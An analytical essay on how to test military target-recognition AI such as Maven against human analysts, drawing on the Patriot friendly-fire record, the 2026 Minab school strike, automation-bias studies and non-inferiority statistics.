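In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor looking from an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which looked from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but confident that it was right 90% of the time.

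The 90% was thus the program's own estimate of its success, not a score from an earlier test. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the first sensor and did not say how many trials were run.

The change was mainly a covariate shift, because the images looked different but a missile seen from above should still be labelled a missile. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which change reduced performance most. The angle alone could have caused the drop. When the training and test views differed by 45 degrees, the accuracy of Shaya's radar classifiers averaged 26%, although those were different sensors and targets.

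Two safeguards would have helped little here. If the original data contained no overhead views, testers could not have predicted the loss by reweighting old results. Referring only low-confidence images to an analyst would have missed most of the errors, because the program reported low confidence on so few images.

Simpson blamed the training data. Defense One cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who explains that such failures occur when developers have too much data from one viewpoint and too little from others. The testing itself went fairly well, though, because someone tried a second sensor while the program was still experimental, which exposed a problem that thousands more images from the first sensor would not have.

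### What testing missed in the Patriot missile system

Patriot, an American air-defence system, entered service in the early 1980s, long before modern image recognition. Its software classifies the objects its radar tracks and can recommend or carry out an engagement. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, and the official studies that followed are unusually informative about how test evidence can fail.

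Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The first, a Royal Air Force Tornado, was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March, according to a British accident summary quoted in The Register (2004). The second, a US Navy F/A-18, was shot down on 2 April. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

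The error rate in these events can be calculated per engagement or per flight. American Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. With so few engagements, the 95% interval is 5% to 48%. The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at the defended areas and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 2% of engagements. Defense Science Board (2005) figures put the number of coalition flights at 41,000, or roughly one aircraft shot down for every 20,000 flights. By the rule of three, showing in advance that the rate was that low would have taken about 60,000 independent flights without a mistake.

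Testers had nevertheless found the underlying weakness. Hawley reviewed some 20 years of assessments and found that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in software upgrades, and operators' training did not include the warnings. The Army assumed operators would compensate for the errors, but no test checked whether they could. In the Tornado incident, the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

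The crews were also poorly prepared to overrule the machine. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had declined. Test officials treated soldiers' performance as secondary and relied heavily on questionnaires. Hawley objects that operators who don't know a new system well can't report what they failed to notice.

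Conditions in 2003 differed from those Patriot was set up for. According to the Defense Science Board, its operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. This is close to a label shift. Even if Patriot was no more likely than before to misclassify any given aircraft, an alarm was more likely to be false because there were so many aircraft and so few missiles. The electronic system that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly also performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises.

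The Board adds that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, so these weaknesses can be treated only as contributing factors. But the Army's 2006 test of revised Patriot software supports the diagnosis. Crews had not reached their training objectives, and Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software mostly ignored these problems.

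For a vehicle recogniser whose output is checked by an analyst, the equivalent mistake would be to test the recogniser alone and assume the analyst will catch its errors. Testers have to show trained analysts deliberate errors at a realistic pace and count how many they catch.

### Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign

The United States used the Maven Smart System on a much larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, an interview published on 27 March (Bateman and Manson, 2026), gives totals of about 6,000 targets within ten days and 7,800 by the time of the recording.

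These totals do not measure accuracy. A strike adds one to the count whether it destroys a rocket launcher, a dummy or a family's lorry. The published total would be 7,800 whether 78 of the targets (1%) or 780 (10%) were mistakes. If the error rate stays the same, a tenfold increase in strikes also produces ten times as many mistakes.

The totals also do not measure how well Maven recognizes images. Some targets may have been on lists from before the war, and the public record does not show how many began as computer-vision detections. The platform also uses language models, but Manson explains that these sped up decisions after targets were found and did not find targets in images.

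Reporters have learned most about one strike, because it went wrong. On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that the failures included gaps in the intelligence about the site, a compressed timetable, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI.

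The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the military's records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. It also says that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently chose the school.

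Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of 23 October 2026, and AI's role remained unresolved. Officials close to the investigation count heavy reliance on AI among several causes, but the evidence so far does not show that a recognition error caused the deaths.

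An ordinary accuracy test would probably not have exposed this weakness, because a recogniser could have outlined the building perfectly while the database was wrong about who used it. Officials said some staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Testers can check an expectation like this by entering records with known errors and counting how many the system flags.

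### Unknown answers and missing failures

Unlike a test set, data from combat do not come with labels. After a strike, investigators may find only wreckage or be unable to reach the site. Even large official studies can leave the result in dispute. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, review a prolonged public argument over how well Patriot had worked in 1991, which centred on two Army studies and an analysis by two MIT scientists.

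Finding out what a strike hit also takes staff. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that the Defense Secretary cut US Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one shortly before the Iran war. With fewer people looking for mistakes, a force will record fewer of them even if it makes as many as before.

A force might count a detection as correct whenever an analyst accepts it, but this measures agreement rather than accuracy. One officer in Manson's book, whom Kraus quotes, described accepting Maven's conclusions one after another in a "rapid staccato". Analysts who work like this will accept many of the system's errors, so its recorded accuracy will be too high.

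Missed targets are harder still to count, because they trigger no alarm and so nobody reviews them. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them targets, the system raised 293 alarms and missed five targets. Analysts who checked every alarm would learn the system's precision exactly but nothing about its recall. They would have to examine about 4,400 of the 9,707 vehicles without an alarm, picked at random, for a 95% chance of finding even one of the five missed targets. Analysts sometimes discover a missed launcher when it fires, but launchers that fire are not a random sample of those the system missed.

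### Selective disclosure

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about these systems. According to Kraus, Project Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, and its budget is classified. Kraus also says the people Manson interviewed may have given her a curated view. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot and the Army's own inquiry reports are also classified.

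Published stories about systems in use can mislead even when they are true. In one from Manson's book, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. But the team had chosen the video because a person had been slow to react, so the comparison was bound to make people look worse than they usually are. To compare analysts with Maven fairly, testers would need a random sample of all videos, including those in which the analyst reacted at once and Maven detected nothing. Early models' labelling of clouds as flying school buses is also memorable, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

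### Software that changes between observations

A system may change before armies can gather enough field results to judge it. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which companies revised the Maven software and the 18th Airborne Corps tested it in exercises. Manson says that at the start of the war in Ukraine, the models were not adapted to snow or tanks, and developers retrained them overnight. If the 90-day cycle has continued, the companies have had time to produce about ten new versions since Bloomberg published its figures.

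Frequent updates often help users. In one case that Probasco reports, soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and developers quickly improved it. Field observation is most useful for finding problems like this, which people can notice without calculating an error rate and which testers may not have thought of.

Each update splits the evidence about a system's error rate between versions. Suppose a recogniser processes 1,000 independent images in a year without an error, and its developers replace it every quarter. All 1,000 images together suggest an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate. Only 250 of them come from the current version, and those alone support a bound of 1.2%. To use the other 750, the army needs a reason to believe that the latest update made nothing worse, and records that show which version produced each answer.

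## Studies of human performance on the same tasks

An army that wants to require "no more errors than a human" must first measure human error rates. The 84% reported for soldiers alongside Maven came without details of who the soldiers were or how much time they had, and both can change error rates a great deal. Error rates also depend on how willing each person is to raise an alarm, which is easier to overlook.

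### Trading misses for false alarms

Psychologists analyse such decisions with signal detection theory. It assumes that each image gives an analyst an impression of how much the object looks like a target. Real targets give stronger impressions on average, but some other vehicles also look like targets. The analyst raises an alarm whenever the impression is stronger than a threshold. Skill is the distance between the average impressions from targets and from other vehicles, measured in standard deviations. The analyst can raise or lower the threshold without any change in skill.

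Suppose an analyst with a skill of 2.5 examines 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them targets, and the impressions follow bell curves of equal width:

| Analyst's threshold | Targets found | False alarms | Share of all vehicles wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (avoids false alarms) | 67 | 198 | 2.3% |
| Middle | 89 | 1,046 | 11% |
| Low (avoids misses) | 98 | 3,245 | 32% |

All three rows describe the same analyst. In the row with the lowest overall error rate, the analyst misses a third of the targets. Testers should therefore report misses and false alarms separately and tell participants how serious each kind of error is.

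State of mind can also affect such decisions. In *Signal Detection on the Battlefield*, 249 students judged whether people in briefly shown photographs were friends or enemies. Insignia were always a reliable cue, while headdress, facial expression and sex were uninformative. Beforehand, the students imagined scenes meant to make them think about either protecting themselves or taking revenge, and the two kinds of scene affected their detection of enemies and allies differently. The size of the effect may not carry over from students looking at faces to trained analysts looking at vehicles.

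### Who looks, at what and for how long

Two studies of aircraft identification show how much results depend on who is tested. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They then practised on five images, with nothing hidden, no time limit and feedback after each answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave this task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice images correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

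Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets got 23% wrong and the comparison group 48%, so the human error rate on this task depended on which group was tested.

Military training is only one possible reason for the gap. The cadets were volunteers from a single country, and they took the test three years later than the others. They also earned course points for finishing the survey, not for answering correctly, so 77% may be below what they could achieve. The results also can't show which cadets were best at the task. Their scores had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, but with five images each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 19 points if all cadets were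 equally good.

The error rate also depends on what people have to decide, since an analyst who can see that something is a tank may still not know whose it is. Researchers have long distinguished between detecting an object, recognising what kind of object it is and identifying its exact type. In *Human recognition of infrared images II*, Sanders and Currin (1991) had observers tell modern armoured vehicles apart at various resolutions, with separate tasks for friend or foe and for exact type.

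Image quality and viewing time are easier for testers to control. Birkmire, Karsh and Barnette (1991) trained people to identify the silhouettes of eight military vehicles, then hid the silhouettes in 12 levels of random noise. This kind of test produces a curve of performance against image quality, and a single percentage is one point on that curve. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* similarly reports the viewing times nine observers needed to detect animals with 60%, 75% or 90% accuracy. On harder identification tasks, people did clearly better than chance after seeing an image for 17 milliseconds or less, though camouflaged vehicles are likely to take longer.

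A fixed time limit can put very different pressure on different people. In *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, Coury and Boulette (1992) trained 20 people to read a system's state from a display until they met a set standard, then tested them with 100%, 50% and 25% of the time each usually took. The design would also suit a targeting task. Testers could study fatigue similarly, by testing the same analysts at the start and end of a shift.

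Training can also raise the human standard. Vehicles look unfamiliar through thermal sights, which show heat from engines and other parts. O'Kane and O'Connor (1998), in *Strategy for combat vehicle thermal recognition training*, tested software that teaches the shapes and positions of these heat sources. Their experiment with 109 soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, indicated that the training was effective. Comparing a recogniser with soldiers without this training therefore sets it an easier target than necessary.

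People do some tasks so badly that matching their performance would mean little. In *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone*, 16 observers tried to identify people in drone video. In a separate check, they had recognised an average of 75% of these people. With the drone video, they mistook strangers for people they knew about as often as they correctly identified people they knew. That comparison rests on only 14 observers, so the true rates may differ somewhat. Even so, a system that only matched these observers would be a poor basis for deciding whom to attack.

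### Mistakes in real operations

No laboratory can reproduce the fear and confusion of combat, which is a reason to look for error rates in military records. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, in which troops deliberately fired at people they mistook for combatants.

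In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one of them with what looked like a weapon. The post had been attacked every day of the previous week. The people were girls gathering grass with sickles, and the soldiers' attack killed one girl and wounded four. In signal detection theory, a week of attacks gives soldiers a reason to lower their threshold for judging something a threat, which leads to more false alarms even if they see as well as before.

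A strike in Uruzgan province in February 2010 caused 23 civilian casualties. A drone crew had watched the group's vehicles for hours while imagery analysts elsewhere studied the same video. The analysts told the crew that children were present, but the ground forces who made the decision never learned of this. A test of the analysts alone would have counted their report of children as a success. A human baseline for a whole targeting process therefore has to include the people who pass on information and those who act on it.

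CNA's figure of one half is a share of casualties, not an error rate. Suppose misidentification causes 50 of 100 civilian casualties, and strikes on valid targets cause the other 50. If more precise bombs reduce the second number to 10, misidentification's share rises to 83%, even though troops identify people as well as before. Calculating an error rate would require the number of times troops looked at someone and decided whether to shoot, including the times they correctly held fire, and casualty figures don't include that number. A hundred wrong decisions would be an error rate of 1% if troops made 10,000 decisions, but 0.01% if they made a million.

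Figures for friendly fire have the same problem. According to CNA, it caused 19 of the 109 US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003, or 17%. But at least ten Marines died in one incident at Nasiriyah, when American pilots attacked a company after being told that no friendly forces were in the area. If the 19 include these ten, the share without that incident would be 9%. *Who Goes There*, a report by the US Congress's advisory office OTA, puts friendly fire at 10% or more of total losses in the few historical cases with good data. The share also rises when the enemy inflicts fewer losses, even if troops make no more mistakes.

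Human performance can also improve. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures, for example by establishing before an operation what normal civilian activity looked like. CNA reports that these measures reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions. An army that based its human baseline on the period before the change would therefore set a lower standard than one that used the period after it. CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people, but states would have to count decisions, or at least engagements, in the same way for both and under similar conditions.

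### What a human baseline has to include

Published comparisons of people and machines often leave out information that readers need to judge them. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) describe common mistakes in measuring people for these comparisons. They note that some studies may not report how many people took part or how expert they were.

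*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, sets requirements that would suit a military test. Evaluators should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the machine's. They need to justify how they summarise human performance only if the figure is neither an average nor the same measure they use for the machine. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why one was inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference.

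The number of people tested matters as much as the number of images. Suppose analysts' true error rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With four analysts, the choice of analysts alone creates a margin of error of about five points either way, however many images each one sees. With 25 analysts, the margin falls to two points. The analysts tested should also be like those who will do the work, because a test of 25 instructors might give a precise error rate that doesn't apply to working analysts.

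Test conditions should also match the job. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a warning that differences in how people and machines receive a task can hide what each can do. An analyst who normally watches moving video and can ask a colleague will probably do worse with single cropped images. The army needs to know how well analysts do their usual work, and such a test would instead measure how well they do the recogniser's task. Payment and feedback should also reward accuracy, which the cadets' course points did not.

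### When the answer key is wrong

Testers often rely on people to decide what an image shows. If three labellers each get 10% of images wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong on 10%, but the labels look reliable because the labellers always agree.

Shared errors can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, including 50 of dummy launchers that fooled every labeller, so the answer key lists them as real. An analyst is fooled by all 50 and gets 20 of the other images wrong. A recogniser is fooled by only 10 of the dummies and gets 30 of the others wrong:

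| | Measured against the labels | Measured against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 2% wrong | 7% wrong |
| Recogniser | 7% wrong | 4% wrong |

The test penalises the recogniser for the 40 dummies it identified correctly. If developers had trained it on labels with the same mistake, it would probably have learned the mistake, and the test would not have revealed that the analyst and the machine were both wrong.

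*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks evaluators to define a correct answer and explain why their answer key is valid. For vehicles, the best key is a record of which vehicle was where. Testers have this record when they place the vehicles themselves, but for images from a war they may need a later ground inspection or data from another sensor. When an image causes every labeller to make the same error, adding more labellers won't correct it.

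### Analysts who take advice from a machine

In most military uses, a person sees the machine's answer before deciding, so testing each alone isn't enough to determine how well they will perform together. People may follow bad advice (automation bias) or reject good advice (algorithm aversion).

After the practice round, participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment tried to identify ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each one, and some of its features were partly or completely hidden. In most cases they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong. They were told that it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. Participants could then change their answers.

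People changed their first answers 23% of the time. The advice was right about half the time, so it would have contradicted only about half of the first answers, and the rate among people it contradicted may have been as high as 46%. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. People who had done well in practice were also less likely to change their answers.

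These figures measure willingness to switch, whether or not the advice was correct. The experiment can show what makes people rely on a machine, but it can't predict the error rate of analysts who use a good one. Participants had no reason to expect that an "extensively tested" AI would be right only half the time.

Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how often participants followed AI advice when it was wrong, in the easier scenarios where they could check the answer for themselves. The estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group. They also report figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Reading 3.9% as the chance that a cadet will accept wrong advice would understate the risk by about half.

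The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in 44% to 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion was more common than bias. It describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the reported total of 516 is close to the number of all trials with AI advice. That number would be about 524, since 236 cadets each had five easier scenarios and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice. Many of the "rejections" were therefore probably cadets keeping an answer because the AI agreed with it, so the rate is weak evidence of distrust.

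Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. If an army overstates how well it has tested a recogniser, its analysts may check the results less carefully. Better systems can also increase this risk. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

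Neither experiment tested whether people notice a target when the machine raises no alarm, so tests of analysts working with a recogniser should also include targets the recogniser missed.

### Whether the pair beats the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results, corrected for small samples.

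People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). For tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as vehicle recognition does, g was −0.27.

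Where people outperformed the AI, combining the two beat either alone (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

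An analyst could therefore help most where the recogniser is weak, such as in snow, and reduce accuracy where it is stronger. The average doesn't show whether this would happen in a particular unit, because results varied greatly between experiments and few resembled military work. Comparing a human-machine pair with its better member is also a strict test, because researchers choose the better member after seeing the scores, which tends to favour whichever was lucky. A small loss of average accuracy may be acceptable if the analyst prevents the most serious errors, which these measures don't count separately.

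Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern when they used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers on generative AI, which produces content such as text. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35), although the second figure comes from only 171 of 1,955 results. The agents may have missed studies or copied numbers wrongly, and people checked only a small part of their work. The 2024 analysis is more relevant to recognisers, because an ordinary vehicle classifier is not generative AI.

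Dividing the work between a person and an AI may help. In most of the earlier experiments, the AI gave advice on every case and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, too few for a clear result. In the newer analysis, combinations that divided the work did better, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other differences between the experiments could explain this. Sending only doubtful images to an analyst is one way to divide the work, and an army can test it against having the analyst check every image.

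### A Pentagon system for testing people and AI together

The journalist Michael Peck reports that in March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies to propose a system for comparing people alone, AI alone and teams of both. The system must measure workload and ease of use as well as mission success. Evaluators should be able to repeat each test while simulating stress and failing networks, and to attack the AI deliberately.

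The project, called Mystic Depot, also covers the benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov, these must break a mission into measurable tasks, resist gaming and distinguish between levels of performance. Their baselines are to come from openly available AI models. Such baselines help to compare suppliers, but comparing a system with a trained analyst would depend on the trials with people.

The Pentagon also wants to test new models continuously as they appear. Software can test a new model on the same images overnight, and results for people working alone remain usable as long as the task and their training stay the same. But a new model may make different mistakes, which analysts may find easier or harder to notice. Each major update would therefore need a new trial with analysts using the model, which can go only as fast as the analysts work.

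## Comparing machine and human: how to design the test

An army that has measured its analysts' error rate can compare a recogniser with them. To be testable, the claim that the recogniser is "no worse than a human" must specify the people, the task, the conditions, the error measure and the largest difference the army will tolerate, called the margin. An example of a testable claim is that, given the same two-minute drone clips, filmed in clear weather or rain, the recogniser names the wrong type of vehicle at most two percentage points more often than the brigade's trained analysts do at their normal pace.

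*Sample Size Calculation for Clinical Trials of Medical Decision Support Systems* (Rebrova and Gusev, 2022) describes the equivalent comparison in medicine. Each patient gets the new test, the old test and a reference test that supplies the correct answer, and the people carrying out each test don't know the results of the others. Rebrova and Gusev want doctors, not statisticians, to set the minimum acceptable performance, because it depends on how errors affect patients. For a recogniser, the commanders who will bear the consequences of its errors should set the margin. They also need a reason to want a system that is only no worse than human analysts, such as greater speed or a need for fewer analysts.

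### The non-inferiority test

Suppose analysts get 10 of 100 images wrong and the recogniser gets 16 of another 100 wrong. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from the recogniser being about 3 points better to 15 points worse. If an army treated "no significant difference" as "no worse", suppliers would have a reason to ask for small tests, because these are less likely to detect a real difference.

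A non-inferiority test avoids this by assuming at the start that the recogniser is worse by at least the margin. The recogniser passes only if the results make that assumption implausible. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for drug trials, sets out the usual procedure. Testers fix the margin in advance, calculate a 95% interval for the difference, and check that the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. A recogniser that is worse by exactly the margin then has a 2.5% chance of passing.

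Take 2,000 independent images that both the recogniser and an analyst have labelled, with a margin of two points:

| | Analyst right | Analyst wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser right | 1,695 | 95 |
| Recogniser wrong | 105 | 105 |

The recogniser is wrong on 10.5% of the images and the analyst on 10%. Only the 200 images on which one was right and the other wrong affect the difference. If b and c are the two counts, 105 and 95, and n is the number of images, the standard error of the difference is

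√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error is 0.71 points. The interval is the difference of 0.5 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.9 to 1.9 points, so the recogniser narrowly passes. With counts of 110 and 90, the interval would reach 2.4 points and the recogniser would fail.

A recogniser can pass even if it makes more errors than the analyst. If the analyst's error rate is 10%, a margin of two percentage points allows up to a fifth more errors. An army could set the margin at zero, but a recogniser exactly as good as its analysts would then pass only 2.5% of the time, however large the test. It would have to be better than they are to have a good chance of passing. The European Medicines Agency says that a drug that passes does not automatically win approval, because regulators also weigh its other effects and the quality of the trial.

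### How many cases the test needs

Testers usually want a power of 80%, meaning that a recogniser as good as the analysts passes four times out of five. If the recogniser and the analysts see different images and both have an error rate of p, the number of images each needs is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

where M is the margin. The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% risk of passing a bad system, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p at 10% and M at two points, each group needs about 3,500 independent images. Halving the margin quadruples that number to about 14,000.

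If the machine and the human label the same images, the share of images that only one of them labels correctly replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. With a share of 10%, the test needs about 2,000 images. The share is smaller, and the test shorter, when the two tend to make errors on the same images. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, the share ranges from the difference between the two error rates to the value for unrelated errors, which here is 18%. At 18%, the paired test needs 3,500 images, as many as each group needs in the unpaired test. Testers seldom know the share beforehand, but they can count these images partway through and adjust the size of the test without checking whether the machine or the human is more accurate so far.

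The test needs far more images when errors are rare. If analysts mistake one ambulance in 1,000 for a military lorry, and the army again tolerates a fifth more errors, each group needs about 390,000 ambulance images.

All these figures assume independent images. With 60 images per flight and a correlation of 0.2 between images from the same flight, the design effect is 12.8, which raises the requirement from 2,000 images to about 25,000, from some 420 flights. In a paired test, the correlation that matters is in the difference between machine and human results. It may be low if bad conditions affect both equally, but if snow affects only the machine, pairing doesn't remove the correlation.

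The analysts are a sample too, so the test's power depends on how many take part. If their true error rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, reaching 80% power takes about 50 analysts, even with unlimited images.

### Tests that are too easy

Carelessness can make a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because anything that obscures a difference between machine and human brings the measured difference closer to zero. In a test meant to show that one is better than the other, carelessness usually makes success harder. The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity, and warns that a trial without it may be impossible to interpret.

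Suppose a recogniser gets 13% of difficult images wrong and analysts get 10% wrong. The 3-point difference exceeds the allowed margin, so the recogniser should fail. If testers add an equal number of images so clear that nobody gets them wrong, the difference falls to 1.5 points, which is within the margin. Random mistakes in the answer key also shrink the measured difference, by 40% on a yes-or-no task if a fifth of the key's answers are wrong.

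The agency also expects applicants to check that the established treatment performed about as well as in earlier trials. An army can likewise check its analysts' error rate against their usual one. If they usually get 10% wrong but got 20% wrong in the test, they may have been tired or untrained on the equipment, and matching them is weak evidence that the recogniser is as good as analysts normally are.

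### When the ranking reverses

The example recogniser gets 2% of clear-weather images and 30% of snow images wrong. Suppose the army's analysts get 8% and 12% wrong:

| Share of images over snow | Recogniser | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| 25% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 16% | 10% |

The recogniser does better than the analysts if less than a quarter of the images show snow, and worse if more than a quarter do. A supplier who tests in a mild autumn and a critic who tests in January could therefore honestly report opposite conclusions, even if the recogniser and the analysts haven't changed.

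If the machine does better than the human in every condition, or worse in every condition, changing the mix of conditions can't reverse their ranking. An army therefore needs separate results for any condition in which the ranking might plausibly change and whose share of future use it can't predict. Snow meets both criteria, as does camouflage, whose share depends on the opponent. A condition that only makes both machine and human slightly worse, such as light haze, can stay in the average.

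Supporters of comparison can respond by requiring the recogniser to pass in each important condition, but this takes much more data. If a recogniser as good as the analysts has an 80% chance of passing in each of five conditions, and the results are independent, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Restoring the overall chance to 80% takes about 3,400 pairs per condition, or 17,000 in total. Finding large weaknesses takes far less data. About 80 independent snow images per group would usually be enough to show that a recogniser with a 30% error rate does worse than analysts with a 12% error rate, though the army would need more than one snow flight to collect them.

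With separate results for each condition, the army can also divide the work. If snow were present in half the cases, using the recogniser in clear weather and analysts over snow would give an error rate of 7%, lower than either achieves alone.

### Errors with different costs

An average error rate counts a missed launcher and a false alarm at a farmer's lorry as equally bad. Suppose a test uses 1,000 targets and 1,000 other vehicles:

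| | Targets missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| Analysts | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The recogniser makes fewer errors in total, but the analysts do better if the army considers a false alarm more than 1.33 times as bad as a miss.

Testers can address this by weighting each error by the harm it does, but they then also need to know how common targets are in use. If 1% of 10,000 vehicles are targets, the same rates give the recogniser 4 misses and 1,386 false alarms, and the analysts 12 misses and 792 false alarms. The recogniser is then better only if a miss is more than about 74 times as bad as a false alarm. Testers should report this break-even figure, because commanders may be unable to agree on an exact weight but can probably say whether it is above or below 74.

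Testers can avoid weighting misses against false alarms by setting a limit for each. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* describes methods for medical tests that must be non-inferior both in finding disease and in clearing healthy people. With a margin of two points on each type of error, the recogniser above would pass on misses but fail on false alarms. Developers could raise its threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more targets. This approach needs thousands of images of targets and thousands more of other vehicles. An analyst who notices that half the vehicles in a test are targets may also raise alarms more readily than at work.

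### Errors repeated by every copy

Suppose an opponent introduces a new design of dummy launcher and 100 posts each see one. If each post has its own analyst, who has a 10% chance of being fooled independently of the others, about ten posts will be fooled, and more than 20 will be fooled only about once in 1,000 such cases. If all the posts instead use copies of one recogniser, and a tenth of new designs fool it, the average error rate is still 10%, but all 100 posts are fooled one time in ten and none are fooled the rest of the time.

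People can share errors, for example when they were all given the same wrong briefing. But an opponent who finds a design that fools one copy of a recogniser can expect it to fool the other copies until developers change the model.

A limit on the number of wrong identifications from a single cause would address this better than a limit on the average. An army could try to meet it by using models with different training, or by withdrawing a model quickly after the first few errors. To show that a recogniser meets the limit, testers need many different dummy designs. By the rule of three, about 30 designs without a failure would support the claim that fewer than a tenth of designs fool it, provided the tested designs resemble those the opponent will use. If the army relies on withdrawal, it also needs to know how quickly someone would notice the errors.

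### More decisions

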